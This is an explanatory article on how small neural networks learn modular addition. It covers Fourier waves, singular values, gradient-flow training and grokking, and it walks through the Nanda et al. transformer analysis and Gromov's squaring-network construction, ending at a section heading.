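# Modular arithmetic in neural networks, explained through linear algebra and dynamical systems

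## Modular addition, the networks trained on it, and the mathematics needed

Modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way, with p = 12. Since 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on this operation and then studied how the trained networks work. The weights are regular enough to interpret. When plotted against the numbers they correspond to, they look like sampled cosine waves. Linear algebra explains what such weights compute, and treating training as a system of differential equations explains how they could arise. Both explanations rely on the fact that adding a fixed number modulo p is equivalent to rotating a circle by a fixed angle.

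### The task

With p = 7, the available numbers are 0 to 6. The sum 2 + 3 is 5 as usual, but 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The addition table has 49 entries. Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the left, with the first number moved to the end.

Modular addition appeals to researchers partly because its table is finite and small. Even p = 113, a common choice, gives only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so an experimenter can test a network on every pair it did not see in training instead of on a sample. Researchers also know the correct rule in advance, so they can check any proposed explanation of a network against it. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) counts p^(p²) possible tables for two inputs, nearly all of them random, with no rule to find. *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* (Liu, 2023) used a random table as a control. A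 small network memorised the training entries but never got the others right, and its weights looked like noise, whereas the same inspection showed waves after training on addition. The waves therefore depend on the task, and the network's design and the inspection method are not enough to produce them.

Modular addition has become a standard exercise in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists modular arithmetic in toy models among the studies that followed the early work on image networks.

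Numbers usually enter the network as one-hot vectors, which have p entries, all zero except for a 1 in the position of the number represented. For p = 7, the number 2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't place 3 next to 4 or make 6 larger than 1. The network has to learn any arithmetic structure from the training examples.

### The two standard networks

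The simpler design is a two-layer network. Write e_a and e_b for the one-hot vectors of the inputs a and b. In the form that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, use, the output is

f(a, b) = W σ(U e_a + V e_b).

U and V are the input matrices, with one row for each of N hidden neurons and one column for each of the p numbers. W is the output matrix, with p rows and N columns. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, and squaring, which makes exact calculation much easier. Since multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector just picks out a column, the formula for one candidate answer c is short:

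f(a, b)[c] = Σ_m W[c, m] · σ(U[m, a] + V[m, b]).

Each neuron m thus has three lists of p weights, one indexed by a, one by b and one by c, so a network of N neurons has 3Np weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list for both inputs (U = V), which reduces the total to 2Np. Its main experiments use p = 23 and 512 neurons. That gives the network 23,552 weights for a table of 529 entries, which is ample room to memorise it.

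The p output numbers are logits, one score for each candidate answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network's answer is the candidate with the largest logit. Its margin on an input pair is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong answers, so a positive margin on every pair means perfect accuracy.

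The other standard design is a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same type as those behind language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the best-studied example, with p = 113, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network takes three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", as input and outputs its answer at the position of "=". Each token becomes a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then copy information between positions, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result.

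| Matrix | Size | Job |
|---|---|---|
| W_E (embedding) | 128 × 113, plus a column for "=" | turns a one-hot vector into a vector of 128 numbers |
| W_pos | 128 × 3 | adds a vector that marks the token's position |
| W_Q, W_K (one pair per head) | 32 × 128 | set how much weight "=" gives to each token |
| W_V, W_O (one pair per head) | 32 × 128 and 128 × 32 | determine what the head copies |
| W_in | 512 × 128 | feeds the neurons |
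| W_out | 128 × 512 | carries the neurons' output back |
| W_U (unembedding) | 113 × 128 | turns the final vector into logits |

Let x_a, x_b and x_= be the three token vectors after the position vectors are added. Each head computes three attention weights that sum to 1 and takes the corresponding weighted average of the token vectors. Adding the heads' outputs to x_= gives a vector h. The neurons compute n = ReLU(W_in h), up to a constant offset for each neuron, and the logits are W_U(h + W_out n).

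Nanda and colleagues found that "=" gives only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention to itself on average, so the heads in effect mix a and b. They also found that removing the direct path from h to the logits does not change accuracy. We can therefore write logits ≈ W_L n, where W_L = W_U W_out is a single matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. The transformer then ends as the two-layer network does, with one matrix applied to a layer of neurons, but before that layer it combines a and b using attention weights that depend on a and b instead of a plain sum.

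### Shifts and the waves they share

Let S be the p × p matrix that moves every number forward by one, so that S e_a = e_{a+1}, with the last number going round to 0. Its entries are all 0 or 1, with a single 1 in each column. Adding b means applying S b times:

S^b e_a = e_{a+b}.

These powers of S are the shift matrices. Because a + b = b + a, they commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result.

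An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) gives a short argument that commuting matrices can share eigenvectors. Suppose Sw = μw, and let B be any matrix that commutes with S. Then S(Bw) = B(Sw) = μ(Bw), so S multiplies Bw by μ too. If the eigenvalues of S are all different, S multiplies only w and its multiples by μ. Bw must then be a multiple of w, so w is also an eigenvector of B. Since every shift commutes with S, the eigenvectors of S are eigenvectors of every shift.

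Finding them takes a few lines. Entry by entry, Sw = μw reads w[j−1] = μ w[j]. Going once round all p entries returns to the starting point, which forces μ^p = 1. There are exactly p such complex numbers, all different and equally spaced around the unit circle. The eigenvectors are

w[j] = exp(iωj) = cos(ωj) + i sin(ωj), with ω = 2πk/p and k = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

They are waves, and the frequency k is the number of full turns a wave makes over the numbers 0 to p − 1. The waves follow from the rule of addition alone. Bamieh presents this derivation as a way to discover the discrete Fourier transform, the change of basis that writes a list of p numbers as a sum of such waves.

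For real numbers it is easier to keep the cosine and the sine of each frequency as a pair. Frequencies k and p − k then describe the same pair, so for odd p the distinct frequencies run from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Any list x of p real numbers becomes

x[j] = constant + Σ_k α_k cos(ω_k j + φ_k).

The amplitude α_k is the height of the wave and the phase φ_k is the angle by which it is shifted. With p = 7 there are three frequencies, hence three amplitudes, three phases and one constant, which makes seven numbers for a list of seven. For a neuron's output weights, indexed by c, the usual letters are β and ψ in place of α and φ. A one-hot vector contains every frequency equally:

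e_a[j] = 1/p + (2/p) Σ_k cos(ω_k(j − a)).

At j = a, all the cosines equal 1 and the total is 1. At any other j, the cosines add up to −1/2 and the total is 0.

The circle appears once one looks at a single frequency. Each number a has the coordinates (cos ωa, sin ωa), a point on the unit circle at angle ωa, and adding b rotates that point by ωb. For p = 7 the angles in degrees are:

| Number | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
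|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 51.4 | 102.9 | 154.3 |
| 2 | 102.9 | 205.7 | 308.6 |
| 3 | 154.3 | 308.6 | 102.9 |
| 4 | 205.7 | 51.4 | 257.1 |
| 5 | 257.1 | 154.3 | 51.4 |
| 6 | 308.6 | 257.1 | 205.7 |

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the angles at k = 1 are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add to 462.9, allowing for rounding, which is 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, the angle of 2. At k = 2 the angles are 154.3 and 51.4, which add to 205.7, again the angle of 2. Adding angles gives the remainder automatically because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle. When p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 places all p numbers at different points, but with p = 6 and k = 2, 0 and 3 land on the same point. Theorists often assume a prime p for this kind of convenience, though Gromov's construction does not need one.

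In coordinates, the rotation is the schoolbook rule for sums of angles:

cos ω(a+b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb
sin ω(a+b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.

Every term on the right is a function of a times a function of b. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training, uses the same fact in another form, that the modular addition target is diagonal in the Fourier basis. Frequency k of the answer therefore depends only on frequency k of the two inputs, so the task splits into a separate multiplication for each frequency.

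This also shows why the network needs an activation function. Without one, each logit would be a number depending on a and c plus a number depending on b and c. For a fixed a, the correct answer a + b takes each candidate value exactly once as b runs over all p values, and the same is true for a fixed b as a varies. Averaged over the whole table, the correct answer's logit would then equal the average logit of all candidates, so the margin could not be positive everywhere. Squaring a sum avoids this problem because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy.

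### Singular values and rank

Eigenvectors suit square matrices such as S. For the rectangular weight matrices of a network, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as

M = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The input directions v_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions u_i. The singular values s_i are non-negative and listed in decreasing order. For each i, M multiplies the component of its input along v_i by s_i and sends the result out along u_i. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. In a trained matrix hardly any are exactly zero, so in practice people count the ones that are clearly larger than the rest and call that number the approximate rank.

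A matrix made from a single wave has rank 2. An example is M[c, j] = cos(ω(c − j)), which equals cos ωc cos ωj + sin ωc sin ωj. For p = 7 it has 49 entries but only two nonzero singular values, both 3.5, with the cosine and the sine as their directions. A shift matrix of the same size has full rank, with seven singular values all equal to 1. Low rank therefore suggests that a network uses few frequencies. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, W_L could have rank 113 but has approximate rank 10, with two directions for each of five frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) uses the same analysis on a network that reads its inputs one after the other, and matches twelve pairs of singular vectors of the output matrix to Fourier frequencies.

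When two singular values are equal, as the 3.5s are, any rotated pair of directions in the same plane fits equally well. The singular value decomposition therefore identifies the plane but not the phase within it. It may also mix two different frequencies of equal strength, so separating them requires the Fourier transform.

### Training as a differential equation

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged or summed over the training pairs. A network that assigns equal probability to all p answers has an average loss of log p, about 4.73 for p = 113. Some researchers, including Gromov, use squared error instead.

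Put all the weights into one long vector θ and write L(θ) for the loss. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers L fastest. Most experiments add weight decay, a term that steadily shrinks every weight. One step is

θ → θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ),

where η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. If the steps become very small, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve that obeys

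dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ.

This is gradient flow, and it makes training a dynamical system: the weights are the state, and the equation says how each state moves. With the decay term alone, every weight would shrink as exp(−λt). The loss term has to push back. Wang and colleagues write the balance for a single neuron, with θ_m for its weights (and time measured so that η drops out):

½ d‖θ_m‖²/dt = −⟨θ_m, ∇_m L⟩ − λ‖θ_m‖².

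A neuron's weights grow only while the gradient of the loss enlarges them faster than weight decay shrinks them. They trained networks with different values of λ on 80% of all pairs, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random numbers. With λ = 0, the network fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, but got 0% of the unseen pairs right. At λ = 0.0001, it reached almost 100% accuracy on the clean, corrupted and unseen pairs. At λ = 0.0005, it still generalised but no longer reproduced the wrong labels, and at λ = 0.001, training did not converge.

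Gradient flow idealises the training used in experiments. Many experimenters use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients and applies weight decay separately. He et al., for example, train their main networks with AdamW and ReLU, but their theory assumes gradient flow, a squaring activation and no weight decay. Both the theory and those main experiments use all p² pairs for training. This makes the dynamics cleaner, but it leaves no unseen pairs with which to observe a network going from memorising to generalising.

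### The discovery of grokking

That transition made the task famous. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer of width 128, with about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings, to fill in missing entries in the tables of a dozen operations, most of them modulo 97. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to this rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples.

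Division modulo a prime is closely related to addition, because every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6, and dividing them subtracts the exponents. Power and colleagues point out that, for a network that receives numbers as unrelated symbols, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1.

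The million-step delay was partly deliberate, because Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1 and stopped at 100,000 steps. On a table of composed permutations, with 25% to 30% of the entries used for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even with 95% of the entries. The paper also contains an early hint of the circle. In a two-dimensional plot of the output weights for modular addition, lines joining each number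 to the number eight places further on formed a ring.

Later work made the effect easy to reproduce on addition itself. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 with λ = 1, fitted its training set early but generalised only after around 10,000 passes through it, across five random starts. Gromov got the same delayed generalisation from a two-layer network with squaring, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so neither attention nor weight decay is necessary for it. Google's PAIR research group calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". There are still competing explanations for the delay.

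### What a network computes, and why training arrives there

Wang and colleagues call the question of which calculation a trained network's weights carry out the reverse question. The evidence for answering it comes from inspecting the weights, removing parts of the computation to see what fails, and doing algebra on idealised weights. The forward question is why gradient descent, starting from random numbers, ends at those weights and not at others. The evidence for answering it comes from the differential equation and from tracking the weights during training.

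Answering the reverse question does not settle the forward one. That waves can solve modular addition does not mean training must find them. The run with λ = 0 ended at weights that fitted every training example and failed on all the rest. Similarly, a theorem about gradient flow in a two-layer network with squaring does not establish what a particular transformer trained with AdamW computes.

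## What inspection and ablation of one trained transformer showed

Nanda and colleagues answered the reverse question for one transformer by analyzing its weights. They trained five networks on addition modulo 113 and studied one, the main model, in detail. After 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its loss on the unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the correct answer. They concluded that the network adds two numbers by composing two rotations.

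### The proposed algorithm

The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos ωa and sin ωa, and b into cos ωb and sin ωb, for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products into cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b), following the rule for sums of angles.
3. For each candidate c, the output weights compute cos ω(a+b−c) = cos ω(a+b) cos ωc + sin ω(a+b) sin ωc.
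4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

Step 3 rotates the sum back by the angle of c. If c is the correct answer, no rotation remains and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the sum, 9, has the same angle as 2, so c = 2 scores 1. The values 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the Clock algorithm, because people reason the same way when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. (The "pizza" of their title is a different algorithm, which they found in closely related networks.)

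Only step 2 is hard for a network, because it has to multiply two quantities that both change with the input, and no fixed matrix can do that. In step 1, the network can look up the values of each wave instead of computing trigonometric functions, because it needs each wave at only 113 points and the embedding matrix can store any 113 values. Step 3 needs only a matrix multiplication, because cos ωc and sin ωc are fixed numbers in the output weights.

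### Why one frequency is not enough

The correct answer always has the largest cosine, so a single frequency would in principle be enough, but the margin is small. With p = 113, the points on the circle are only 3.2 degrees apart. At k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015.

Choosing another single frequency does not help. Because 113 is prime, changing k only reorders the same 113 points around the circle, so some wrong answer always lies next to the right one. At k = 14 it is the answer eight places away, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full 113. Several frequencies together do help, because a wrong answer that scores well at one of them usually scores badly at another. The main model uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the scores are:

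| Distance from correct answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 | 6.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

The immediate neighbour, which almost tied with the correct answer at k = 1, now scores about 7.0 lower. The answer eight places away nearly ties at k = 14, but k = 35 puts it on the opposite side of the circle. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 places away in either direction. They score 0.94 or higher at three of the five frequencies, but their total is still 2.41 below that of the correct answer. This margin is about 1,500 times larger than with one frequency.

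A network could also widen a small margin by making its logits larger. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a single cosine would need a height of about 10,000, while five equal cosines would need about 7 each. Very large logits require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

### Waves in the weights and activations

The first evidence for the algorithm comes from the embedding matrix W_E. Each of its 128 rows is a list of 113 numbers, one for each input value. Nanda and colleagues took the discrete Fourier transform of every row, then combined the 128 results into one strength for each wave. A matrix of random numbers would have similar strength at all 56 frequencies. The trained matrix had non-negligible strength at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those, which are called the key frequencies of the main model.

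The same pattern continues through the network. Across all pairs of inputs, the attention that head 0 gives to a repeated with frequency 35, and the output of neuron 0 repeated with frequency 42. A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes a table over a and b as a sum of products, each with one wave in a and one in b. For the logits, only 20 of the 12,769 components were large. Each key frequency contributed four of them: cos ωa cos ωb, cos ωa sin ωb, sin ωa cos ωb and sin ωa sin ωb. These are the products in the formulas for cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b).

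Other networks also concentrate on a few frequencies, though to different degrees. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured the share of the embedding's squared strength in its five strongest frequencies, for networks trained modulo 97. The share was 98.5% in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention. The comparison used one random start per network, and the transformer's five frequencies included frequency 0, which is a constant.

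Nanda and colleagues call this first line of evidence suggestive. It shows that the network represents numbers as waves, but a different calculation could use the same waves. The pizza algorithm, for example, also starts from numbers on a circle.

### From the neurons to the logits

Stronger evidence comes from W_L, the map from neurons to logits, with its approximate rank of 10. The algorithm predicts what the ten directions are:

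W_L[c, m] ≈ Σ_k (cos(ω_k c) q_k[m] + sin(ω_k c) r_k[m]),

where m numbers the neurons, and q_k and r_k are lists of 512 weights. Nanda and colleagues built this approximation from the five key frequencies and subtracted it from W_L. The size of the remainder, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, was under 0.55% of the size of W_L.

This form says which waves the network writes into the logits. It leaves open whether the neurons supply the right multipliers. If n is the vector of neuron outputs, the algorithm requires q_k · n to be a multiple of cos ω_k(a+b), and r_k · n to be the same multiple of sin ω_k(a+b). By the rule for sums of angles, q_k · n should then contain cos ωa cos ωb and sin ωa sin ωb with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured values were:

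| k | Coefficient of cos ωa cos ωb | Coefficient of sin ωa sin ωb | Fit to cos ω(a+b) | Fit of r_k · n to sin ω(a+b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The last two columns give the fraction of variance explained, which is 100% for a perfect fit and 0% for a formula no better than a constant. The coefficients match to within about 8%. They also show that the network relies more on frequencies 42 and 52 than on its others, unlike the worked example, which weighted its frequencies equally.

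Finally, they fitted the logits themselves with the formula

logit(a, b)[c] ≈ Σ_k A_k cos ω_k(a+b−c),

which has only five free numbers, the heights A_k. The complete set of logits has 113³ entries, about 1.44 million, and the formula explained 95% of their variance. When they used the formula's values in place of the network's own logits, the test loss (the loss on unseen pairs) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

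### Where the products come from

Attention forms some of the products. Since "=" gives almost no attention to itself, each head divides its attention between a and b. The share that goes to a depends on two scores, one looked up for each input:

share = sigmoid(C[a] − C[b]).

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In each head the list C is close to a single wave, with frequency 35 in head 0, 42 in heads 1 and 3, and 52 in head 2. One wave explains between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variance in each list. Over the range that occurs, the sigmoid is also close to a straight line, so

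share ≈ ½ + γ(cos(ωa + φ) − cos(ωb + φ)),

where γ is a constant that differs between heads. Replacing the sigmoid by the best straight line even reduced the test loss slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Now suppose a head copies the vector z(a) from the first token and z(b) from the second. Its output is the average of the two, weighted by the shares:

½(z(a) + z(b)) + γ(cos(ωa + φ) − cos(ωb + φ))(z(a) − z(b)).

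The entries of z(a) are waves in a, so the second term contains products of a wave in a with a wave in b. Heads 0 and 2 work this way, each copying mostly its own frequency. Heads 1 and 3 copy nearly identical vectors that contain all five key frequencies, but their values of γ have opposite signs, so their second terms cancel and together they only add z(a) + z(b). Nanda and colleagues suspect that these two heads make up for an embedding that weight decay keeps small.

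This accounts for products at frequencies 35 and 52. The network also needs products at 14, 41 and 42, which have to come from the neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a degree-2 polynomial in the waves of one frequency. This polynomial has nine terms: a constant, the four waves cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb, and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, with 44 in the group for k = 14. The weights from each group to the logits contain only the cosine and sine of that group's frequency.

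A good fit describes a neuron's output but does not explain how ReLU produces a product. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that Nanda and colleagues found simple descriptions of what enters and leaves the hidden layer but left the layer itself as a black box, whose behaviour could be confirmed only by running it on every input. He and colleagues later filled this gap for two-layer networks with an exact account, and Yip and colleagues did so for a related transformer with provable error bounds.

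### Removing parts of the calculation

A formula can fit a network's activity well and still miss what its answers depend on. Ablation tests for this. Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the main model's computation and measured the test loss again:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 well-fitted neurons by their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b) parts of the neurons' output | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
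| Keep only the ten directions q_k and r_k in the neurons' output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions had the largest effect. It raised the loss above the 4.73 of uniform guessing, even though 502 of the 512 dimensions of the neuron outputs were intact. When the 56 frequencies were removed from the logits one at a time, the loss rose only for the five key frequencies, and it rose significantly for each of them.

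The improvements in the table are less impressive than they look, because every row except the fifth describes a network with perfect accuracy. One wrong answer among the about 8,900 unseen pairs would raise the average loss to at least 7 × 10⁻⁵, and the losses in these rows are lower than that. These rows show that the parts Nanda and colleagues kept are sufficient. The slight gains suggest that the parts they discarded were mostly noise.

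These ablations run the unmodified network on all 12,769 pairs, collect the outputs in one table, and remove waves from that table, leaving the inputs and weights unchanged. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Nanda called this "a kind of weird thing to do and reasonable to take issue with". *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) made a related test on the input side, using networks trained modulo 31. It ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first-layer weights, which required no data, then kept or removed the leading ones and compared the results with those for 20 random choices of frequencies. These networks also relied on a small set of input frequencies.

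Nanda and colleagues analyzed one trained network in full and repeated the main checks on others. The four networks trained from other random starts each used three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one and 2, 9, 19 and 31 in another. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies instead lowered the loss in every case. They also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers. For most of these networks the sum of cosines explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits.

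The formula fitted a few networks less well. One network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and the formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits, while its accuracy stayed above 99.95%. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had embeddings that were not sparse in frequency. With a dropout rate of 20%, the formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues still classify all of these networks as variations of one algorithm, although the formula leaves a quarter or more of the variance unexplained in the poorly fitted ones.

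### Restricted loss, excluded loss and three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves the finished network depends on, they could measure how far those waves had developed in copies of the network saved during training. They defined two measures, both computed from the logits.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b) terms of the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do if it used only the clock algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It should be much higher than the normal loss if the network gets its answers from the clock algorithm, but only slightly higher if the network has memorised the pairs, because there is no reason for memorised answers to be concentrated on five particular frequencies. Nanda told AXRP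 that this assumption about memorisation is not entirely obvious, since memorised answers might use those waves too.

For the main model, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | high | starts to fall | rises |
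| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies. In the second phase, training loss stays low and the network still fails on unseen pairs, but excluded loss rises steadily, so the network's answers on the training pairs increasingly depend on the key frequencies. The sum of squared weights falls over the same period. The network suddenly improves on unseen pairs only in the third phase, when the sum of squared weights drops sharply and the embedding quickly becomes sparser in frequency.

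The clock algorithm is therefore largely in place before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. Until the jump, the memorised part of the network adds large, essentially arbitrary values to the logits for unseen pairs, and these outweigh the correct signal from the waves. A network saved during this period generalises better if everything but the key frequencies is removed from its logits. The gradual rise in excluded loss is also evidence against the idea that the network wanders at random until it finds a general solution.

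The networks from all five random starts finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised. Circuit formation and cleanup also overlap somewhat. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and since it already leaves out most of what memorisation contributes, the clock algorithm must still be improving. Nanda told AXRP that the paper had not rigorously explained why the final drop is so abrupt when the changes behind it are gradual.

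Both measures require knowing the network's key frequencies. These differ from run to run, so nobody can calculate restricted loss for a new network until it has finished training and someone has read the frequencies from its weights. Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. Researchers then don't need to know which frequencies matter, but they still need to know that the network uses frequencies. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behaviour is retrospective in the same way, because researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had no method for predicting when a network still in training would begin to generalise.

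## An exact calculation of how the hidden layer finds the sum

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the hidden layer multiplies waves. For a two-layer network, the calculation is short enough to do by hand if the neurons square their inputs and the weights are perfect cosine waves. Gromov published a set of such weights in 2023. He and colleagues later calculated the exact logits of a similar network and checked the calculation's assumptions against networks they had trained.

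### Gromov's weights

Each neuron m has one frequency and three phases: φ for the weights on a, φ′ for the weights on b, and ψ for the output weights. In Gromov's construction the weights are

U[m, a] = cos(ωa + φ)
V[m, b] = cos(ωb + φ′)
W[c, m] = cos(ωc + ψ), with ψ = φ + φ′.

The phases are random apart from the rule for ψ. Every possible frequency appears, and a wide network has many neurons of each frequency.

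Write A = ωa + φ and B = ωb + φ′. The neuron adds the two waves and squares the sum:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The output weight then multiplies everything by cos(ωc + ψ). A product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the sum of their angles plus half the cosine of the difference, so the neuron's contribution to the logit of c is a sum of nine waves:

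| Wave in | Height | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | ½ | 0 |
| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ + 2φ′ |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2φ′ |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ − φ′ |
| 2b − c | ¼ | φ′ − φ |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ + φ′ |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ + 3φ′ |
| c | 1 | φ + φ′ |

Only the wave in a + b − c has the same phase in every neuron. When the output layer adds N neurons, this wave reaches N/2 at the correct answer. The other eight waves have random phases and largely cancel, leaving a remainder of roughly √N. The wave in a + b − c therefore reaches 50 with a remainder of about 10 for 100 neurons, and 5,000 with a remainder of about 100 for 10,000 neurons. The different frequencies reinforce one another only at c = a + b.

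The construction is therefore approximate, but its accuracy rises with width. Widening the network adds more copies of the same frequencies with different phases. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, which Gromov explains by saying that training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. In these networks, φ + φ′ − ψ clustered around 0, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the task to other groups, where trained networks also had single-frequency neurons whose two input phases add up to the output phase.

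The formula for the weights can be adapted to related tasks. For a² + b² modulo p, replacing a with a² and b with b² inside the input waves is enough. For (a + b)², the formula gets only about half of the answers right, because a nonzero square has two roots modulo p and the output weights can use only one. Gromov had no formula for multiplication.

### One neuron with shared input weights

He and colleagues use one list of weights for both inputs, so φ′ = φ. Let the input weights be α cos(ωj + φ) for each number j, and the output weights β cos(ωc + ψ) with ψ = 2φ, which is Gromov's rule for two equal input phases. The two input waves add up to

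α cos(ωa + φ) + α cos(ωb + φ) = 2α cos(ω(a−b)/2) cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ).

Squaring this gives

2α² cos²(ω(a−b)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(a+b) + 2φ)].

Multiplying by β cos(ωc + 2φ) gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of c:

α²β cos²(ω(a−b)/2) · [cos ω(a+b−c) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

The first cosine in the brackets is largest at the correct answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and can favour any candidate, so a single neuron is unreliable. The factor in front depends on the difference between a and b but not on c or φ, so it scales the neuron's whole contribution without changing which candidates the neuron favours.

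### Cancellation and the three peaks

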